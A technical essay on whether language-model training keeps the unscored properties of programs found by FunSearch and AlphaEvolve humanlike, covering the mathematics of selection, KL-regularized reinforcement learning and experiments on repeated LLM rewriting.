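# Does a language model's training on human text keep unscored properties of its discoveries humanlike?

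## The claim and the systems it is about

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for new mathematical constructions and new algorithms. In each, a language model writes candidate programs, and ordinary software runs every candidate and scores the result. The better programs go back to the model as material for its next attempt, and the cycle repeats thousands or even millions of times.

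The score measures how good the result is. It mostly doesn't depend on the program's variable names, its layout, or whether a mathematician could follow it. Even so, researchers have sometimes learned new mathematics by reading the winning programs. One explanation is that the model learned to write from human code and mathematics, and keeps human habits wherever they don't affect the score. On that view, nothing keeps a system that learned without human examples, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, close to human practice. A language model might also drift away from human practice after enough further training on automatic rewards.

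### An evaluator that counts vectors

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible cap set for a given n. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line, or equivalently, no three add up to zero modulo 3. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

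The language model in FunSearch writes only a priority function, a short piece of code that gives each vector a number. A fixed skeleton program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule. The evaluator runs the whole program, and the score for each n is the number of vectors in the set. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 vectors, a new record.

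Now suppose two priority functions produce the same 512 vectors. One has a variable named "reflections" and a comment about symmetry. The other has one-letter names and a loop that does nothing. Both score 512. Naming, comments and layout are *unscored properties* here, meaning features of the output that the evaluator's score does not depend on. (The useless loop cannot grow forever, because FunSearch discards programs that exceed its time and memory limits.)

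AlphaEvolve's evaluators for mathematical problems can be just as narrow. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the largest graph with some property. The evaluation function runs the evolved code, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

### The loop

The part of such a system that generates candidates is the *proposer*, and in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve it is a language model. The *evaluator* is the program that checks a candidate and gives it a score, or accepts or rejects it. In its simplest form the loop runs like this:

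1. Draw one or more earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them in a prompt and have the model write a new version.
3. Run the new program and score what it produces.
4. Store it if it is valid, and start again.

FunSearch usually draws two programs, sorts them from worse to better, and leaves the body of a third version for the model to write. It needs on the order of a million samples, and each function it evolves is perhaps 10 or 20 lines long. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. A longer file leaves more room for stylistic choices that the score doesn't measure.

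FunSearch never changes its language model's weights, but it does change the prompt. After many rounds, the model is continuing programs that earlier rounds produced, in which a human may have written only the skeleton. Freezing the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the style of the programs will stay the same.

These systems also leave fewer properties unscored than one might assume. When several FunSearch programs have identical scores, the database favours those with fewer characters as parents, so even a long variable name counts slightly against a program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve's database may use program length and code complexity to keep its population diverse. Novikov and colleagues also describe an option in which a separate language model grades the simplicity of each program and the system adds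 that grade to the scores. With that option on, simplicity is scored, so a simple program is no evidence for the claim about human training.

### What training puts into the proposer

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, including code and mathematics. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. A loop counter named "i" is likely, while a counter named with forty random letters is very unlikely, as is a function that computes the same quantity six times and discards five of the answers. The *prior* is the probability that the proposer gives to each output before any selection by score.

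Genetic programming, the older method of evolving code, has no comparable source of habits. It changes programs at random, using a set of permitted edits that a person must design for the problem. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), a precursor of FunSearch, replaced those random edits with a model that had learned from changes human programmers made to code, aiming for a mutation "more like a human than a stochastic event". An academic who works on evolutionary algorithms makes a similar comparison in the blog post *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, saying that the language model tends to return complete, valid and readable code, while classic genetic programming produces very strange programs, many of which do not work. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it is why the claim is plausible.

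*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) further trains a pretrained model. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check, such as unit tests or a proof checker, marks each attempt as right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that passed. This adds a pressure toward correct answers that pretraining lacks, but no human judgement of style, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, ugly or elegant. FunSearch selects from the outputs of a fixed model, whereas RLVR changes the model and so can change any human habits the prior contained.

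In *self-play*, a system learns from the results of games against itself, without human examples. AlphaZero learned this way, starting from the rules of the game. People still influenced its training by choosing the rules and designing the learning algorithm.

### Russell's prediction

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known reason to expect unscored properties to go badly wrong. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

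In the cap set case, the objective depends on the size of the set, and almost everything else about the program is unscored and so belongs to the remaining variables. On a naive reading, Russell's sentence implies that the program will have gibberish names, absurd nesting and a lot of dead code.

Optimization can change a variable that the objective omits if that variable shares a constraint with those the objective includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a case in which a person values several attributes, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and a shared constraint means that more of one attribute leaves less room for the rest. One of their examples is a content recommendation system whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. All four draw on the same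 limited attention and space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any diversity remained, the system could score higher by giving up a little of it for more revenue.

So the damage in their model comes from competition over a shared resource. This matters for FunSearch, because giving a variable a sensible name doesn't make a cap set smaller. Some unscored properties of programs do compete with the score. A clear method may be too slow for the time limit, and a general method may lose to a hack that fits only the test inputs. The theorem gives good reason to worry about properties like these. If a property doesn't compete with the score, changing it leaves the score the same, and Russell's "often" gives no basis for predicting which way the property will move.

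Something else must therefore determine the unscored properties, and in a search with a language model the obvious candidate is the model's prior. The claim is that training on human text acts as an *implicit regularizer*, meaning that it keeps solutions near a preferred form even though no term in the score rewards that form.

### The claim in three parts

Stated in full, the argument makes three assertions that need separate evidence:

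1. The prior that a language model learned from human work shapes the unscored properties of what it discovers, and keeps them humanlike.
2. Systems that learn without human data lack this influence.
3. More reinforcement learning on correctness weakens it.

The cleanest test of whether the prior shapes unscored properties would keep the evaluator fixed and change the proposer, for example by replacing a language model with random mutation. Comparing FunSearch with AlphaZero gives much weaker evidence because they differ in task and design as well as in training data. A test of whether reinforcement learning gradually removes the prior's influence would ideally compare the same model at several stages of training, since two different released models differ in too many other ways.

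No single paper appears to set out this whole argument, and attributing it to the people who built FunSearch or AlphaEvolve would be wrong. Romera-Paredes and colleagues come close to the first assertion when they discuss why FunSearch tended toward symmetric solutions. They note that such solutions take less information to specify, and add that models trained on human code have a "natural bias" toward code with similar traits, a bias that traditional genetic programming lacks. They make this remark about symmetry in passing and do not extend it to self-play or further training.

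Their main explanation for readability, however, is that FunSearch searches for programs that build a solution, while most computer searches look for the solution itself, and a program is easier to read than its output. One of their sets has more than 200,000 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. Google DeepMind (2023) likewise said in its announcement that FunSearch favours concise programs that humans can interpret. But a program produced by random mutation might also be easier to read than a list of 200,000 vectors, so this kind of readability does not show that training on human text made the programs readable.

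Later research does treat the prior as influencing the search. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes such systems as guided largely by raw scores and the model's implicit prior. Its concern is whether the prior leads toward useful algorithms, especially on new problems where existing knowledge may not be enough. This is a separate question from whether the prior also keeps the algorithms' style human.

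### Humanlike, readable, short and typical of a language model

People often use these descriptions as if they were interchangeable, and much of the confusion about the claim starts there.

*Humanlike* means close to a named body of human work on a named measure. For example, one could compare the lengths of machine-written proofs with the lengths of proofs in mathlib, the large human-reviewed library of the proof assistant Lean. Without both, calling something humanlike is little more than an impression. A program is *readable* if a competent reader can follow it. Plenty of human code isn't readable, so a physicist's hurried analysis script may be thoroughly humanlike and nearly impossible to follow. A *short* program may not be readable either. Programmers who compete to solve a task in the fewest characters write programs that hardly anyone can follow.

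The hardest case to separate is output that is *typical of language models*. For example, a program with a tidy explanatory comment above every line is readable and broadly resembles human code, but a working mathematician would probably never write it. Its style still comes from the model's prior. If a search keeps producing programs like that, the prior is shaping their unscored properties without making them humanlike.

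*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) approaches this problem by removing the score. It has a language model rewrite programs repeatedly, without selection, to test whether the rewriting produces new structures or pulls programs into a restricted region. Because no evaluator chooses among the programs, any pattern must come from the model and its instructions. The experiment can therefore reveal the model's own tendencies, but it does not show whether humans share them.

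FunSearch's published programs illustrate why "short", "readable" and "humanlike" should be kept distinct. The programs are short, partly because FunSearch prefers short programs as parents, and they are readable compared with a list of vectors. Whether they are humanlike depends on how they compare with programs that people write for similar problems, which can't be inferred from their length or readability.

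### Program text and constructed object

The *program text* is the code that the model writes. The *constructed object* is what that code outputs, such as a set of vectors or a graph. In the cap set case, the text is the priority function and the object is the set of 512 vectors. The prior acts directly on the text, and affects the object only through the code.

A language model can contribute to a discovery without writing any of the object discovered. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in "search mode". In this mode, the model writes a program that searches for a construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and the program's score is the score of the best object it finds. A single call to the model can therefore start a numerical search that goes through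 millions of candidates with little computation, and the model wrote none of them. The evolved search programs are not easy to interpret, but the final constructions are well-defined objects that mathematicians can study. One of them, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, who also co-authored the 2025 paper.

In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, the model has to write a program that works for every size of the problem, so the program's text contains the pattern. If we ignore the mode, or shift from judging the code to judging the object it produces, we could easily reach either verdict on whether "AlphaEvolve's discoveries" are humanlike.

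The distinction also suggests an explanation for elegant results other than human training data. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs may itself act as a powerful prior for simplicity and structure. They note that many attractive mathematical objects, such as the highly symmetric Hoffman–Singleton graph, have short descriptions in code, while the many messy graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program. This preference for structure would come from the programming language and the length of the code, and a genetic programming system with no human training data would share some of it. An elegant object is therefore weak evidence of human influence. Names, comments and the arrangement of the code are a better place to look for that influence, because changing them need not change the object.

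## Theory: what selection by score does to properties the score ignores

If the evaluator ignores variable names, selection by score doesn't change a language model's naming habits among programs that behave identically. But it can still change how common each habit is among the winners overall, and a loop that puts winners back into the prompt can change this far more than a single round can.

### One round of selection

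Write each output as a pair (a, u). The part a contains everything the score depends on, such as the number of vectors in the set and whether the program finishes in time. The part u contains the rest, such as names, comments and layout. Let q(a, u) be the prior probability of that output and s(a) its score. A simple model of selection multiplies each output's prior probability by a factor that grows with its score:

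p(a, u) = q(a, u) × exp(s(a)/T) / Z

The positive number T sets how strongly selection favors high scores. When T is large, selection barely changes the prior. When T is close to zero, almost all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest score. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now hold a fixed and look only at u. Adding up the equation over every possible u gives the total probability of a:

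p(a) = q(a) × exp(s(a)/T) / Z

The score factor is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on u. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels both the factor and Z, which leaves

p(u | a) = q(u | a)

Suppose the model names a variable "reflections" in 30% of the programs it writes to build a particular set of 512 vectors, and "r" in the other 70%. The split among these programs is still 30 to 70 after selection, however strict the selection was.

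The same result holds for selection rules other than the exponential. Suppose a system draws programs independently from the prior and picks the winner by any rule that uses only the a parts, such as a cut-off, a tournament or "keep the best so far". Among programs with the same behaviour, winning doesn't depend on style, so winners with a given behaviour have the same distribution of styles as programs with that behaviour in the prior. The result fails if the rule also uses u, so it doesn't apply to program length in FunSearch, which favours shorter parents.

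The equation also doesn't show that the preserved habits are human, only that they are the model's habits for writing programs *that behave like a*. If a is a record-breaking construction, humans may never have written a program that behaves that way, in which case the model is extrapolating its style from other code.

### Why the overall mix still shifts

An unscored property can still be correlated with the score, as when hard-coded special cases make a program both uglier and more successful. The evaluator doesn't reward the ugliness, but it keeps the program and the ugliness comes along. Adding up the first equation over a instead of u shows how much a style gains or loses:

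p(u) / q(u) = (average of exp(s/T) among programs with style u) / (average of exp(s/T) among all programs)

A style therefore becomes more common if the average factor of its programs is higher than the overall average, and less common if it is lower. Its share stays the same only when the two averages are equal.

Selection by score can greatly reduce the share of readable programs, even when the score ignores readability. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the programs a model writes are readable, and that 1% of the readable programs pass the evaluator, compared with 10% of the unreadable ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 9,500 are readable and 95 of those pass, while 500 are unreadable and 50 of those pass. So 95 of the 145 programs that pass are readable, which is 65.5%, down from 95% before selection.

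This agrees with the conditional result. Before any selection, readable programs made up 65.5% of the programs that would pass, and removing the failures did not change that figure. The overall share of readable programs fell from 95% to 65.5% because the failures were mostly readable.

Now suppose every program in the next round copies a survivor's style but uses a new method, and that readable and unreadable programs pass the evaluator at the same rates as before. The readable share of survivors falls to 16%, and to under 2% after a third round. Each round divides the odds that a survivor is readable by ten, because unreadable programs pass ten times as often. If the pass rates were equal, the share would stay at 95% in every round.

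If instead only half of each new batch copies the survivors' style and the other half comes from the original prior, the decline stops.

| Round | Copying only: readable among new programs | Copying only: readable among survivors | Half fresh: readable among new programs | Half fresh: readable among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 65.5% | 95.0% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 16.0% | 80.3% | 28.9% |
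| 3 | 16.0% | 1.9% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 10.7% |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 52.5% | 9.9% |

When half of each batch is fresh, the readable share settles at just over 52% of new programs but only about 10% of survivors. The prior keeps supplying readable programs, and the evaluator keeps rejecting most of them. Because researchers publish survivors, a model's published record-breaking programs could be mostly unreadable even if it writes readable code most of the time.

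### The limit on a single large draw

The number of samples limits how likely one round of selection is to produce a winner in an improbable style. Suppose a system draws n programs independently from the prior q and keeps the best one. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all programs whose variable names are made of forty random letters. The winner can belong to A only if at least one of the n samples does, and the probability of that is at most n times q(A).

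If q(A) is one in a billion and the system draws a million samples, the highest-scoring sample comes from A at most 0.1% of the time. The bound holds even if every program in A outscores every program outside it.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived the exact distribution of the winner among n samples, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward. They also bounded the *KL divergence* between this distribution and the original one. To compute it, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability, then average over outputs from the new distribution. Earlier papers had treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For a million samples the bound is 12.8 nats, or about 18.5 bits, which limits the total change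 that selection can make to scored and unscored properties together.

The true figure can be much lower. In one of their examples, a model has only two possible outputs, which are equally likely but have different rewards. The divergence then never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), no matter how many samples the system draws, because selection can only remove the worse output.

This limit makes gibberish very unlikely but hardly restricts ordinary mess. If 5% of a model's programs are unreadable, n times q(A) reaches 100% at 20 samples, and from there on the limit rules nothing out. So we would expect a search's output to contain no random forty-letter names even if the prior constrained style fairly weakly.

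A loop that puts winners back into the prompt avoids the limit because the prior changes with the prompt. Suppose that reaching some strange form takes nine edits, and that the model makes each edit in one rewrite out of ten. If the edits are independent, the chance of making all nine in a single rewrite is one in a billion. But if each edit raises the score, the loop can store each partly edited program and start from it next time. Each edit then takes about ten rewrites, so all nine take about 90 instead of a billion.

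The inequality still holds in every round, but it uses the probability of A *given the current prompt*, which is one in ten by the last step. The limit would be strong for FunSearch only if every sample came from the original prompt.

### Neutral drift in a long loop

The nine-edit path needs a score that rewards every step. If the edits don't affect the score, the loop doesn't select for them, and they come and go as the model rewrites each program. Biologists call this kind of change neutral because it doesn't affect which organisms survive.

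The result then depends on the *rewriting operator*, which is the model together with the prompt used to get a new version. Suppose that each rewrite makes a readable program unreadable 2% of the time and an unreadable program readable 8% of the time, and that both kinds pass the evaluator equally often. If 80% of the programs are readable, that share stays the same, because 2% of 80 and 8% of 20 are both 1.6. A mix of styles that an operator's own rewriting leaves unchanged, like this one, is called its *stationary distribution*.

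A search that starts with clear human code ends up with almost the same share of readable programs as one that starts with tangled code. Each round shrinks the share's distance from 80% by a tenth, so after 44 rounds less than 1% of the original distance is left.

Under the drift model, therefore, how the language model writes a program from a blank prompt, or how a human wrote the initial skeleton, has little influence after enough rounds of search. Training on human text still matters through the way the model revises code, but a model could easily write like a person and revise in a way no person does. For instance, if it adds explanatory comments more readily than it removes them, comments accumulate even though the score doesn't reward them. Rewriting without selection, as in *Mutation Without Variation*, is the natural way to find out where an operator drifts.

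Some properties may have no stationary distribution. A program's length has no natural ceiling, so if rewriting adds more than it removes, the program keeps growing until it hits a time or memory limit. This would produce *bloat*, growth in size without a matching gain in score.

A weak correlation with the score also erodes a property much more over repeated rounds than in a single round. Suppose the operator is the same, but unreadable programs pass 1.1% of the time and readable ones 1%. One round of selection lowers the readable share only from 80% to 78.4%. When selection and rewriting alternate indefinitely, the share among new programs settles at about 59%, because selection lowers it a little every round and the operator restores it only slowly. With the tenfold difference in pass rates from the earlier example, it settles at about 9%.

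These figures are averages over a very large population. A real database is finite, so by chance every program in it can end up descended from a single ancestor and inherit that ancestor's naming scheme. Two runs of the same search could then end in different styles even if their operators have the same long-run average. The calculation also assumes one parent per program, while FunSearch usually uses two. The numbers therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the outcome of any real search.

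### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Although reinforcement learning changes the model itself, one common version of it leads back to the formula for a single round of selection.

Developers often include a *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. If y is a whole output, r(y) its reward, π the trained model's distribution and π₀ the reference model's, the objective is

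average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could represent any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the selection formula, with β in place of T and the reference model as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, in which the reward supplies the evidence and the optimum is the posterior.

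Two outputs with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct proof in a human style nine times as often as another correct proof in a bizarre style, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one.

Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is pass or fail, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. This is the reference model with all its failures removed and the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any distribution that never produces a failure. In principle, then, a model could reach perfect accuracy without changing how often it gives one correct answer relative to another.

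In the invented example, the filtered model is 65.5% readable, and a smaller β doesn't lower that figure. The loop's readability fell further, to 16%, because new programs inherited the survivors' style and then had to pass the evaluator themselves. The filtered model keeps whole outputs that have already passed, so selection acts on style only once.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to explain why trained models so often lose variety. If the reference model gives one correct solution a much higher probability than the others, that imbalance persists through training, and a weaker penalty does not reduce it. They regard this as a defect, and it is one for anyone who wants varied solutions. But it favors the claim about human habits, because an imbalance that training cannot remove may reflect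 a human preference. A model can lose variety without losing human style, so evidence of the first loss shouldn't automatically count as evidence of the second.

More worryingly, they also observe that a fixed difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β at 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward bonus of 0.01 makes an output e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to outputs without the bonus. If a developer adds a tiny bonus for a tidy answer format, layout becomes a scored property, and under such a weak penalty the bonus could override almost any human habit that conflicts with it.

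### Training without the penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out, so the objective is just the average reward. If rewards are pass-or-fail, all models that are always correct then score the same, whether they give one correct answer every time or thousands of different correct answers in the same proportions as humans. Which of these models training produces therefore depends on how the training algorithm updates the model.

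One idealized algorithm, *natural policy gradient*, preserves the prior's probability ratios between equally rewarded outputs without any penalty. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that if the model has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, each step multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its *advantage*, which is how much its reward exceeds the model's current average. Equally rewarded outputs have equal advantages, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

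*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the cumulative version, in which the policy after many steps is still the initial policy times an exponential of the summed values. If a whole output counts as a single action, this policy is the KL-penalized optimum, with 1/β equal to the sum of the step sizes. For example, ten steps of size 0.5 give the optimal distribution for β = 0.2. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a stronger penalty, and even a very long run ends near the filtered model.

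Ordinary policy gradient with a softmax, the standard function for turning a model's raw numbers into probabilities, instead changes each output's raw number by the advantage *times the output's current probability*. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. After one step of size 1, the raw number rises by 0.12 for the common correct answer and by only 0.04 for the rarer one. The ratio of their probabilities goes from 3 to about 3.25, although both received the same reward.

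*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Between two correct answers, the expected change in the log-ratio of their probabilities always favours the one that is already more likely, and the effect grows as the gap widens. The paper also reports a small controlled experiment in which three of the possible outputs were correct and every probability could be observed during training. Probability concentrated on the correct output that had been most likely at the start.

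In the softmax calculation, plain policy gradient favors likelier individual outputs, but a style usually consists of many outputs. A human style can therefore become less common relative to another style, even if most correct outputs are in the human style. Suppose the 60% in the example is spread evenly over 600 different programs in varied human styles, while the 20% is a single program that follows a rigid template. Each human-style program has a probability of 0.1%, so its number barely moves, while the template's number rises by 0.04 as before. The ratio of human style to template falls from 3 to about 2.88.

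So in this idealized setting, training favors a repetitive style, even one that starts out in the minority. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy as one option. In a real model, whether training changes the probabilities of the 600 programs together or separately depends on how the model's parameters connect them.

### What could wear the prior away

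Training on correctness erodes an unscored property only when some further cause is present. One such cause is a correlation between the property and the reward, as in the invented example, where readable programs failed more often.

A language model also uses the same weights for everything it writes, whereas the idealized results give every output its own adjustable number. An update that makes a terse successful proof more likely may also make terse writing more likely on unrelated problems. If terse attempts succeed more often on those problems too, the next updates push further in the same direction. This recreates the loop in which survivors pass on their style and compete again, and the 65.5% floor no longer holds.

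Real models also can't represent every distribution, which weakens the guarantee from a KL penalty. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, to which the filtered model assigns probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. He compares two imperfect candidates. One is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in the right proportions, while the other is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second higher, because its extra five points of validity outweigh the distorted proportions. If a model can't represent the filtered distribution, weakening the penalty can therefore move it further from that distribution and concentrate its probability on a few outputs.

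Researchers describe the penalty's part in this differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward objective itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps declining without a penalty, while adding one keeps the model near its starting point and preserves some of its diversity but lowers training accuracy. A developer who wants to preserve the prior may therefore have to accept a less accurate model, which competition between laboratories discourages.

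Sampling noise can also remove a habit. Lochab and colleagues reran their controlled experiment with all the correct outputs equally likely at the start. One output happened to be sampled a few extra times, training amplified the difference, and the probability collapsed onto that arbitrary output. A habit that becomes rare is also hard to recover. If a style appears in one answer out of a thousand and the algorithm samples 16 answers per problem, there is a 98% chance that none of them has the style, in which case training can't reinforce it. This is the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to neutral drift in a small population, except that training amplifies each chance difference.

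Finally, the training objective may be biased, intentionally or not. A rule that divides each answer's reward by its length treats long and short correct answers differently, although the checker accepts both. Lochab and colleagues propose a deliberate bias to remedy lost diversity. Their training penalty pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over correct solutions, and they prove that the even spread is the best policy under two criteria, one of them robustness when some solutions stop working. However, an even spread over every correct program text would erase the human prior. A program with gibberish names would be as likely as the same program with sensible ones, and there are vastly more gibberish names. In practice, their method redistributes probability only among solutions the model samples, which should keep it far from this extreme.

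We need training experiments to find out which of these causes matters in practice, because the algebra doesn't determine how strongly style and reward correlate in real code or proofs.

### Program search with an explicit prior

Some research on program search makes the prior part of the mathematics from the start. Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, search for short formulas that explain a dataset. They state the task as *maximum a posteriori* estimation, which means choosing the program that is most probable given the data. By Bayes' rule this is the program that maximizes

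(probability of the data given the program) × (prior probability of the program)

They label the data term "optimization" and the prior term "regularization", which formalizes the idea that a prior acts as an implicit regularizer. In the notation used above, the most probable output after selection maximizes s(a)/T + log q(a, u). Among programs with the same a, the score term is constant, so the most probable program is the one with the highest prior probability.

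Most search systems sample from the prior rather than maximize it, which affects style. If a model names a loop counter "i" 40% of the time, "j" 30% and "k" 30%, sampling keeps those proportions, while maximizing would choose "i" every time.

Grayeli and colleagues' basic formula uses a penalty on syntactic complexity as its prior, so it explicitly rewards short programs. Their system, LaSR, adds a language model that proposes general concepts and writes formulas guided by them. On a benchmark of 100 physics equations, LaSR solved more than PySR, the genetic algorithm it extends, even when the language model replaced only 1% of the genetic operations. This is good evidence that knowledge from human text helps a search find correct formulas. But we can't tell from it whether the formulas resemble those a physicist would write, except where LaSR recovers the known equation exactly.

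*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the single round of selection described earlier. Its method, LLM-PV, is meant to recover a hidden rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, from 200 labelled examples. The language model is given 100 of the examples and proposes up to five programs. Ordinary software runs each program on the other 100 and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The model never receives the results.

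Without a good prior, the search would be infeasible, because there are about 10²¹ strings of ten characters and the number grows exponentially with length. If the model has probability p of proposing a sufficiently accurate program, the search needs about 1/p attempts, times a modest factor that depends on the desired confidence of success. LLM-PV reached 100% test accuracy on ten of the 13 tasks, whereas a genetic algorithm stayed close to guessing on all but one.

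Singhal and colleagues also prove a guarantee about error on new examples. Let ε be the error rate that counts as good enough, k the number of proposals, m the number of examples held back for checking, and δ the accepted chance of failure. If the model proposes good programs often enough for one to turn up within k attempts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program has an error rate of at most

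ε + 2 × √(log(4k/δ) / 2m)

With five proposals, 100 held-back examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.35. The condition on the model also requires each proposal to have at least a 52% chance of being good. So the guarantee is much weaker than the measured results, though it doesn't require trusting the language model's judgement.

LLM-PV keeps the first program to reach the lowest error and doesn't use style to break ties, so the conditional result applies to it exactly. Among programs that behave alike, the style of the selected program follows the model's own distribution. The error guarantee doesn't constrain style, because a clean primality test and an obfuscated copy that labels every input identically have the same error rate. Singhal and colleagues describe the output as human-readable code, but this is an observation about the programs they obtained, and their proof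 would still hold if every one were illegible.

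## Experiments: how programs change when they are rewritten many times

### Rewriting with no score

In the drift model, the language model's own rewriting determines where an unscored property ends up. *Mutation Without Variation* studies this rewriting without selection, using programs in a tiny language for moving an agent around a grid. The language has a conditional, a loop, a command that runs two steps in order, sensor tests (such as whether there is a wall to the left), logical operators and four actions. It is strongly typed, so each slot in a program accepts only one kind of expression.

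At each step, the model received the current program, the permitted commands and an instruction such as "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." Software checked whether the answer was valid and, if so, gave it to the model to rewrite next. Each chain ran for 300 accepted rewrites. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which made 150 chains.

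The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct *skeletons*. A skeleton is a program's control structure without the details, so replacing "left" with "right" creates a new program with the same skeleton.

The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20, so over 93% of their rewrites returned to one they had already visited. Most chains produced little new after the first 50 to 100 steps, and a chain often alternated between two programs.

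For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with a standard genetic programming operator, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one. These chains averaged about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons. The programming language therefore allowed plenty of variety, so the repetition came from the model and its instructions.

However, the counts don't distinguish a model that pulls programs towards structures it tends to produce from one that leaves the existing structure alone. With the "small mutation" instruction, 30 repeated chains visited an average of only 1.7 skeletons, including the starting program's, and most kept that starting skeleton for all 300 steps.

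That starting program came from a random generator. It has a conditional that moves the agent forward whether or not its test passes, and four turns that leave the agent facing its original direction. A programmer tidying this code would delete both, but in most of these chains the model kept the structure around them through 300 rewrites. A starting program's influence fades only as fast as the model changes the program, and under this instruction the model almost never changed the structure.

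Small differences in wording had large effects. With the smallest program as the starting point, five instructions that asked for slight, small or minor changes each led to exactly four distinct programs, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful" modifications led to 41. An instruction to include "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons over 30 chains, almost the same as random mutation.

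The results also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs and one skeleton in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, with no repeats, and 225 skeletons. The researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the exact ranking of the seven models is uncertain. But since all seven learned from human text, that training alone can't explain why they differed so much.

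People have written little or nothing in this grid language, so there is no obvious human work to compare the recurring structures with. Models might also behave differently in Python, which is far more common in their training data. However, *Mutation Without Variation* cites a similar result from Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), who had language models repeatedly revise ordinary code to make it more readable. The models restructured the code substantially at first, and then successive versions became more and more alike.

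The experiment also did not test whether random mutation makes programs grow without limit, because the researchers capped the depth of the randomly mutated programs at four levels to keep them about as large as the model's programs.

### Bloat without a language model

Without such a cap, genetic programming is notorious for bloat. Much of the added code typically does nothing, such as a term x − x inside a formula. Several explanations exist for why this code accumulates, and more than one can apply in the same run.

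Useless code can protect the useful parts of a program from damage. Suppose a program has 20 parts, ten of which matter, and a mutation changes one part at random. Half the mutations then hit a part that matters. If the program gains 80 useless parts, only one mutation in ten hits a part that matters. Random changes to working code usually make it worse, so the padded program has more offspring that score as well as their parent. Padding therefore spreads even though it doesn't raise the program's score.

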